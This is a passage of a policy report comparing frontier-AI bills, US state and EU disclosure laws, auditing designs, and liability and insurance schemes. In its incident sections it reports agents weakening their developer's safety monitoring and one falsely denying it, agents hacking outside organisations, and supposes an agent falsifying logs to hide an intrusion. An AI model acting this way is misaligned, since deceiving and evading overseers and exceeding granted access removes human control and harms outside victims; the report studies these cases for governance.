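Three federal proposals would go further than the accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December. In the table, a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

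| Proposal | Who tests | Who appoints and pays the tester | Internal deployment | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | External auditor | The developer hires the auditor | Not mentioned in the published deadlines | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | – | – | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | – | – | The federal government, whose approval is required before release |
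| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government appoints them; funding – | Covered: testing comes first | The Commerce Secretary |

Whether FRONTIER and MONITOR repeat Gujarat's old system or its reformed one depends largely on who appoints and pays the tester. If developers can choose among approved organisations, those organisations will compete for their business, and leniency will help them get it. If the regulator chooses the tester and sets the fee, most of this incentive to be lenient disappears. These details could matter more than whether the testers are public or private.

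The proposals also differ in the standards a model must meet. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would presumably test models against the developer's own promises or voluntary standards. SAFE would require models to meet government standards. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans in charge of the work. A separate part would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

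Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and think its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular testing would begin around July 2028. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican.

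### Private auditors or government examiners

The case for private auditors is that they can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government can. Brundage and colleagues point out that a private body can pay more than the civil service, which helps it compete with developers for the same people.

But their own figures show that governments are not always short of experts. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Among leading private evaluators, METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The American testing centre has far fewer resources than the British institute. A government's expertise therefore depends heavily on how much it is willing to spend.

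Government examiners do not depend on developers for business, and the law can give them access that a private firm would have to negotiate. They can also use classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, for instance, an examiner may need to know which steps are difficult and which are already public. For such reasons, Brundage and colleagues expect that level 4 audits will probably need government involvement.

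But a government has its own interests. The United States wants its companies to stay ahead of China's. It also buys frontier AI, and its role as a buyer reportedly influenced its objection to wider access to Mythos. Evaluators who work inside a company could also become too close to it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but the auditors they studied in Gujarat became much more honest when their incentives changed.

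An American official may be no more accountable to people in other countries than an American audit firm is. It is also difficult for those countries to send their own auditors, because US export controls and Chinese data laws can restrict what foreigners may examine. As of January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. They suggest letting several governments appoint board members to the body that oversees auditors, which would at least give some foreign governments a say.

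In Gujarat, government inspections and privately hired auditors had both worked poorly. The reform that worked assigned private auditors at random and had their work checked by colleges that did not compete for the same jobs. A similar design for AI would have private teams do most of the testing, a regulator assign and pay them, and a public institute repeat part of their work. This seems more promising than relying entirely on private or government testers, though nobody has tested it on AI developers.

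### Approving what nobody understands

Private auditors and government examiners could both approve a model they do not understand. The Gujarat experiment offers little help with this problem, because a laboratory could measure the pollution in a sample. The experiment is good evidence that pay and supervision affect whether auditors report what they know, but it does not show whether an AI auditor can find out what it needs to know.

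Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Even a level 3 auditor with access to everything could miss a weakness that the whole industry has overlooked, for example in the best available methods of training models to behave well. A back-check would not reveal the mistake if the second team used the first team's auditing methods, and the agreement between the two teams would make the result look more reliable than it was.

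Researchers could test whether who pays an auditor affects what it finds. They could train several models, hide a known flaw in some of them, assign all the models at random to auditors paid either by the developer or from a central fund, and compare the two groups' findings. Flaws that both groups missed would show the limits of their methods, at least for flaws that researchers know how to create.

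Until auditors can reliably tell whether a model is safe, the law has to settle what happens when they can't. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, the regulator can withhold approval, so the developer may be unable to release the model, whereas a government that can block only models it has found to be dangerous would have to allow the release. Licensing is more cautious but would sometimes delay useful and harmless models. If it applied only to public release, it could also encourage developers to keep their most capable models for internal use, where fewer outsiders would see them.

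## Legal texts and observed practice: what developers must disclose and what they do disclose

A licence for public release would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, but disclosure duties can cover some of them, as California's do. Three American states and the European Union have enacted disclosure duties for frontier developers. The texts are similar enough to compare line by line, and each can be applied to the same hypothetical incident.

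### The rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

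SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading human control. The definition does not mention where the victims live, so 51 deaths in Brazil would count.

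When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models.

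New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write further reporting rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, identifies the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

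Illinois put the audits back when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may see unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the Act does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. The audit is also fairly narrow, covering whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028. The firm considers the three laws a de facto national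 standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate other models. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Developers that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

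Under the Code, developers send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The public will therefore probably learn more from the documents that California requires, while the AI Office should learn more than California's regulator.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
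| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Over 10^25 operations, or designation; no revenue test |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where useful for managing risk |
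| For the authority only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
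| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle critical safety risks | No protection in the Act | Protects the same group as California | General EU whistleblower law; reporting tool at the AI Office |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, refusing a request for information is punishable on its own, and the EU rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Wilson Sonsini note that the AI Office can also require a developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, to restrict or recall a model.

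All three state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a very large model with investors' money could ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine under those clauses.

Whistleblower protection is narrow where it exists. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois protects the same group and also allows reports to its emergency management agency,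 but its Act omits that rule about proof. Neither state includes foreign regulators among the permitted recipients.

### One intrusion under four sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large American developer discovers that one of its internal agents has entered a database at Brazil's health ministry. The agent read some files and changed nothing, and nobody was hurt.

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four situations:

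1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

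The intrusion does not fit any of the first three, because they require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It could fit the fourth if, for example, the agent had falsified its logs to hide its actions from the company's monitors, but someone would still have to judge whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. Otherwise the developer does not have to report the intrusion in any of the three states.

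The answer under EU law is less certain. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. Reading a ministry's files might count as a serious breach, especially if they contained patient records. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

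| Rules | Intrusion only | Agent also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No duty | By 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No duty | By 4 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No duty | By 4 March | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU | Perhaps by 6 March, under the Code | Perhaps by 6 March, under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

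None of the four requires the developer to tell Brazil. If a report reached California or Illinois, officials could pass it to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, so Brazil would depend on the federal government to forward it. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign ministry, though the text does not mention one. An EU member state would be somewhat better placed than Brazil because the AI Office might involve its national authority, but the Act still does not require the developer to notify the victim.

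One possible exception is the duty to report imminent danger. In all three states, a developer that discovers a critical incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must, within 24 hours, tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". If the agent had altered drug doses in Brazilian hospital records, that agency could well be Brazilian. But the duty applies only if the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and three of the four situations in that definition require harm to have already happened.

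A shorter deadline in these laws would not have given Australia earlier notice of the Medicare breach, because the state definitions probably exclude such a breach and the reports do not go to Australia. Earlier notice would have required a duty to notify the operator of the system that the model entered. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may already impose such a duty in some cases.

### Scores for transparency and safety

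Two scoring projects from December 2025 show what developers disclosed shortly before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and how the models are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and what happened after they released their models.

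The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed some companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Harder indicators or less open companies could each lower the average. The range between companies within one year is better evidence, and it supports the California legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

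The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses expert judgement instead. For its *AI Safety Index* of winter 2025, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies in six areas on the American school scale. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, got D or slightly lower. No company scored above D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The grades depend on how strict the panel is. They also depend on what companies disclose, because the experts had no inside access and relied mostly on public documents and survey answers, so a careful company that published little would do badly.

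Neither index measures how safe the models are. IBM leads on transparency but does not build the most capable models. Google has a single grade in the *AI Safety Index*, although its models differed widely in how often they cheated in Gray Swan's 2026 test. Such scores can show that documents exist and that their contents differ between companies. If the scores rise now that SB 53 is in force, the law may have improved disclosure, but rising scores alone would not show that it had made an accident less likely.

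### Alleged breaches and published incidents

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting outside human control. OpenAI denied a breach. According to Fortune, the company said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability was combined with the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

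If the critics were right, the breach would be punishable, because SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework. However, SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for the framework's content. OpenAI wrote the sentence in dispute, and a developer that wants to avoid such disputes can promise less or use vaguer wording. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

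Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the office must first find out about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation is consistent with this objection, since it came from an outside group reading public documents.

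OpenAI has disclosed more about its agents' misconduct than the state laws seem to require. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 published cases by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. On 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of the agents falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

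The false denial is close to the fourth situation in SB 53's definition. It involved deception aimed at the company's own monitoring, and nobody seems to have designed a test to provoke it. It is unclear whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI makes that judgement first, and the public would not know if it filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents.

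Even then, incident counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and notices 10 per cent of them. The next year it has 50 incidents and notices half of them. Its reports rise from 10 to 25 even though its agents have become safer. A regulator could correct for this only if it knew how good the developer's monitoring was.

### Carnegie's assessment of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report by Scott Singer and colleagues, assesses SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments that act early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that lawmakers have evidence for later laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned and which used the phrase "trust but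 verify".

By this standard, the law is a first step that leaves much out. Singer and colleagues want California to build up its evaluation capacity, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on choices the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports. How officials sort reports also matters abroad, since many governments will want reports of serious harm within their own borders.

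The report is more a guide to carrying out the law than a measurement of its effects. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers joined OpenAI. Such ties are probably hard to avoid in a small field, and the report benefits from the contributors' practical knowledge, but the ties are a reason to look for other assessments.

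### The EU's first requests

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and said they would continue after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler thought the requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

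Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that there were dozens of recipients. The office began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit, so reading the answers will take considerable work.

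In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about the RubyGems security incident, named after a service that distributes Ruby software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. If the threshold is unclear, not reporting could be either a breach or a defensible reading of the Act.

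In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases were the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new or part of the August round.

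*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. The Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, but an agent that escapes during a test may be running on a model that nobody in Europe can buy. On a narrow reading, the EU's duties would not apply to some of the internal models that California's law explicitly covers. Both companies could still answer voluntarily, and they have reasons to stay on good terms with a regulator that can recall their other products.

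Four months of enforcement have produced questions, and the reports up to early December do not mention a fine or an order to change a model. Four months is too short to judge the powers weak. The requests have already made a developer answer follow-up questions when its own account was incomplete, which California's law cannot easily do.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Disclosure also depends on what employees may tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

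The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluation group, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the company has authorised, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information METR received and what the researchers' instructions were.

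SB 53 might not protect the employees even if their account is correct. The law covers disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR, a private organisation, is not one of them. The employees would also need reasonable cause to believe that their information revealed a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, and routine technical discussion with an evaluator may reveal neither. The law therefore requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but does not clearly protect employees who speak frankly to those evaluators. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients and require them to keep what they hear confidential, which would address much of companies' legitimate concern about leaks.

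### Paperwork, attackers and trade secrets

A developer's written promises are useful to its critics. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its risk rating, which let readers compare them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Opponents of disclosure laws say the laws just produce paperwork, and the text of SB 53 gives them some support, since a company can comply by publishing a cautious, general framework and following it. Their objection is stronger against smaller developers' reports, which need not contain any safety findings.

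Disclosure could also help attackers, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped, or of which requests get past a filter, could serve as instructions. The state laws let developers remove details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they keep incident reports out of public records. These protections deal with most of the problem, although state agencies then hold sensitive reports that thieves may target. The details that would help an attacker are also often the ones a foreign hospital or ministry needs to defend itself, but under these laws it sees only the redacted documents available to everyone else.

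The laws also let developers redact trade secrets. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They make the first decision about what counts as a secret, so a regulator that reads only the public version cannot tell whether a redaction is justified.

Illinois has the best answer to this, because its auditors will see the unredacted documents, on the company's premises if the company insists. But the state may see less than the auditor. The Act entitles the emergency agency and the attorney general to the audit report "with redactions", while another clause keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records. The Act therefore allows for officials having the full report but doesn't clearly give them a right to it.

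## Economic theory of liability and insurance: when the threat of damages makes developers careful

Audits and disclosure show officials what precautions a developer takes, but someone still has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Under liability, the developer decides and pays damages for the harm that follows. Economists have worked out when the threat of damages leads to enough care, mostly for familiar dangers such as traffic, pollution and medicines.

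### A $40 million precaution

Suppose that a developer's models have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The developer could halve that chance to 0.5 per cent by spending $40 million a year on closer monitoring of its agents. The expected harm (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so the precaution would clearly be worthwhile.

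*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the standard model, in which the aim is to minimize the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. If *x* is the spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident and *h* the harm an accident would cause, the sum is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. In this case, the sum is $200 million without the precaution and $140 million with it.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the precaution and any harm from accidents, so it takes the precaution to save money. Under negligence, if the court requires the precaution, a developer that takes it spends $40 million and owes nothing after an accident, while one that skips it can expect to pay $200 million a year in damages. So both rules lead to the same decision, provided that the court sets the right standard, victims can sue and the developer can pay.

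### What the court needs to know

Negligence cases are harder to decide than strict liability cases, because the court must also work out how much care the developer should have taken. Common industry practice does not settle that question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. That comparison would be much harder for a method of monitoring AI agents, since experts disagree about how well such methods work.

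Suppose the court does not know about the $40 million precaution and leaves it out of the standard. Under negligence, the developer can then skip it and owe nothing, even if it knows the precaution is worthwhile. Under strict liability, it would still take the precaution. The court can also require too much, such as a further measure that costs $90 million and achieves nothing. A developer that complies then spends $130 million, while one that takes only the useful precaution expects to pay $140 million, including $100 million in damages. Complying is therefore cheaper for the developer, even though the extra $90 million is wasted.

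Negligence also does little to discourage activities that are dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $60 million a year and benefit nobody else. After paying for the precaution, the developer keeps $20 million a year, so under negligence it releases the model and leaves others with $100 million a year of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $80 million a year by releasing the model, so it would not release it.

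Under strict liability, a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to keep its software up to date, though courts can counter this by refusing damages to careless victims. The liability system is also expensive to run. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Strict liability probably leads to more claims than negligence, but each claim costs less because nobody has to argue about the developer's conduct. Under either rule, a victim whose loss is smaller than the cost of suing will usually not sue, even if the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented the accident. Victims abroad probably face this problem more often, because suing in another country tends to cost more.

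### Developers that cannot pay and victims who cannot recover

A developer that can pay only $5 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $5 billion of harm or $20 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution then saves it 0.5 per cent of $5 billion, or $25 million, which is less than the $40 million cost. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed in general that such firms take too little care and engage in too much dangerous activity.

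Cross-border harm weakens the incentive in the same way. If the developer can pay the full $20 billion, but three quarters of the harm falls on people abroad who cannot recover anything, it again expects to pay $5 billion after a disaster, and taking the precaution again saves it only $25 million. Even a rich, well-informed developer subject to strict liability at home can therefore have no financial reason to protect most of the people it endangers.

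| Developer | Most it would pay | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, and all victims can recover | $20 billion | $100 million: takes the precaution | $200 million: takes it |
| Can pay only $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 million: does not | $50 million: takes it |
| Solvent, but $15 billion of the harm is abroad and unrecoverable | $5 billion | $25 million: does not | $50 million: takes it if the court counts harm abroad |
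| Can pay only $3 billion | $3 billion | $15 million: does not | $30 million: does not |

Negligence does better in the middle rows because taking care removes the developer's liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. In this example, the developer must have at least $8 billion at stake for strict liability to work, but only $4 billion for negligence. The advantage disappears if the court considers only the $5 billion of harm at home when it sets the standard, because it will then value the precaution at $25 million and not require it. Victims must also be able to prove what the developer failed to do. If they can prove it only half the time, the developer in the second row expects to pay $25 million and skips the precaution; it would take the precaution only if the chance of proof were above 80 per cent. Disclosure duties and audits could therefore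 make negligence law more effective, as long as victims can use the records in court.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those whom nobody sues. The two problems need different remedies. A court could restore the solvent developer's incentive by awarding its domestic victims four times their losses, although those victims would get a windfall and the victims abroad would get nothing. Quadrupling the award would not affect a developer with only $5 billion.

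Some developers are probably judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI companies could survive a liability of that size. Judging by their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases because they might have been able to raise more money from investors. These companies' finances change quickly, so the list may be out of date. For the richest developers, though, victims' inability to recover damages probably weakens liability more than any shortage of money does.

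### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In *Noema*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages are certain to bankrupt the company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for this risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals it.

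Suppose the weakness that could cause the $20 billion disaster also causes small accidents. The chance of a small accident is 10 per cent a year, and the precaution halves that too. On average, there are ten small accidents for every disaster. The developer with $5 billion could never pay the remaining $15 billion of the disaster's damages, so after each small accident the court charges it a tenth of that, $1.5 billion, in punitive damages. The precaution now saves the developer $75 million a year in expected punitive damages, as well as the original $25 million. The total of $100 million is the same as a developer able to pay for everything would save.

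A developer could also respond by preventing only the small accidents. If a $10 million measure prevented all of them but left the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, it would save the developer $150 million a year in punitive damages. The real precaution would then save only $25 million again, and the public would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. Weil accepts that this could happen, and in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he replies that the award should depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident also reduces the larger risk. This is the right principle, but a court would need evidence of how small failures relate to disasters that have never happened. After the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, for example, it would have had to estimate how often an agent that reads a server's files goes on to do something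 catastrophic.

The proposal also depends on small accidents that victims can sue over. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter enough if the most worrying disasters would come without near misses. The proposal would also need changes to current US law, which, by his summary, requires provable negligence and limits punitive damages.

Weil designed these damages for harms too large for a company to pay for, but they could also cover harm abroad. In the cross-border case, the missing amount is again $15 billion, so charging the company $1.5 billion after each small accident at home would restore the full incentive. A legislature would have to let courts punish a company for endangering people outside the country.

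### Compulsory insurance and capped liability

An insurer might be able to pay $20 billion if a developer cannot. But a developer that looks only at expected costs will not buy full cover unless the law requires it. At a fair price, the cover would cost $200 million a year, while the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million because its victims bear the rest.

With compulsory cover, the premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, provided the insurer can see whether the developer has taken it. The developer then takes the precaution because it saves $100 million. An insurer that cannot see this must charge the same premium either way, so the precaution saves the developer nothing, compared with $25 million without insurance. This weaker incentive is called moral hazard, and insurers can reduce it by leaving part of the loss with the client. Shavell (2005),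 in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets, which in AI would mean some start-ups.

Twenty billion dollars is also close to the limit of what insurers can provide. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) therefore proposes dividing the losses into layers, with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

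Capping liability is another way to make the risk insurable. For a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, Trout favours liability that is strict, limited to a fixed amount and exclusive to the developer, so that victims need not work out which of several companies was at fault. Laws on nuclear power contain similar arrangements. With a cap of $10 billion and insurance up to that amount, the precaution saves the developer $50 million, so the developer takes it. If the cap were below $8 billion, the developer would not take the precaution. A cap also removes the developer's incentive to reduce harm that would still exceed the cap, for instance from $20 billion to $12 billion.

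### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own their insurer. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The article argues that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to do this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) gives the example of a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread methods of fire prevention.

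If four developers, each able to pay $5 billion, agree to share any loss equally, each still saves only $25 million from its own $40 million precaution, so sharing losses does not make any of them more careful. But each developer's precaution now also saves the other three a total of $75 million. If all four agree to a rule requiring the precaution, each spends $40 million and saves $100 million, which gives them a good reason to adopt the rule and inspect one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related scheme in which the industry would have to cover what a bankrupt developer could not pay. It predicts that firms would then monitor one another and perhaps form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

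Members of a mutual insurer might also save money by jointly hiding incidents from the courts, or by writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. An outside body would have to inspect the mutual's work.

| Repair, under strict liability | Saving for a developer that can pay $5 billion | Saving for a solvent developer with $15 billion of unrecoverable harm abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $25 million |
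| Punitive damages for near misses | $100 million | $100 million, if the court counts the risk abroad |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can see the precaution | $100 million | $25 million |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot see it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap of $10 billion, insured up to the cap, insurer can see the precaution | $50 million | $25 million |
| Mutual of four similar developers, with a rule requiring the precaution | $100 million | $25 million |

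None of the insurance schemes solves the cross-border problem when the precaution costs $40 million. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, and it expects none from people who cannot recover damages. Insurance would protect people abroad only if the law or the policy gave them a way to claim.

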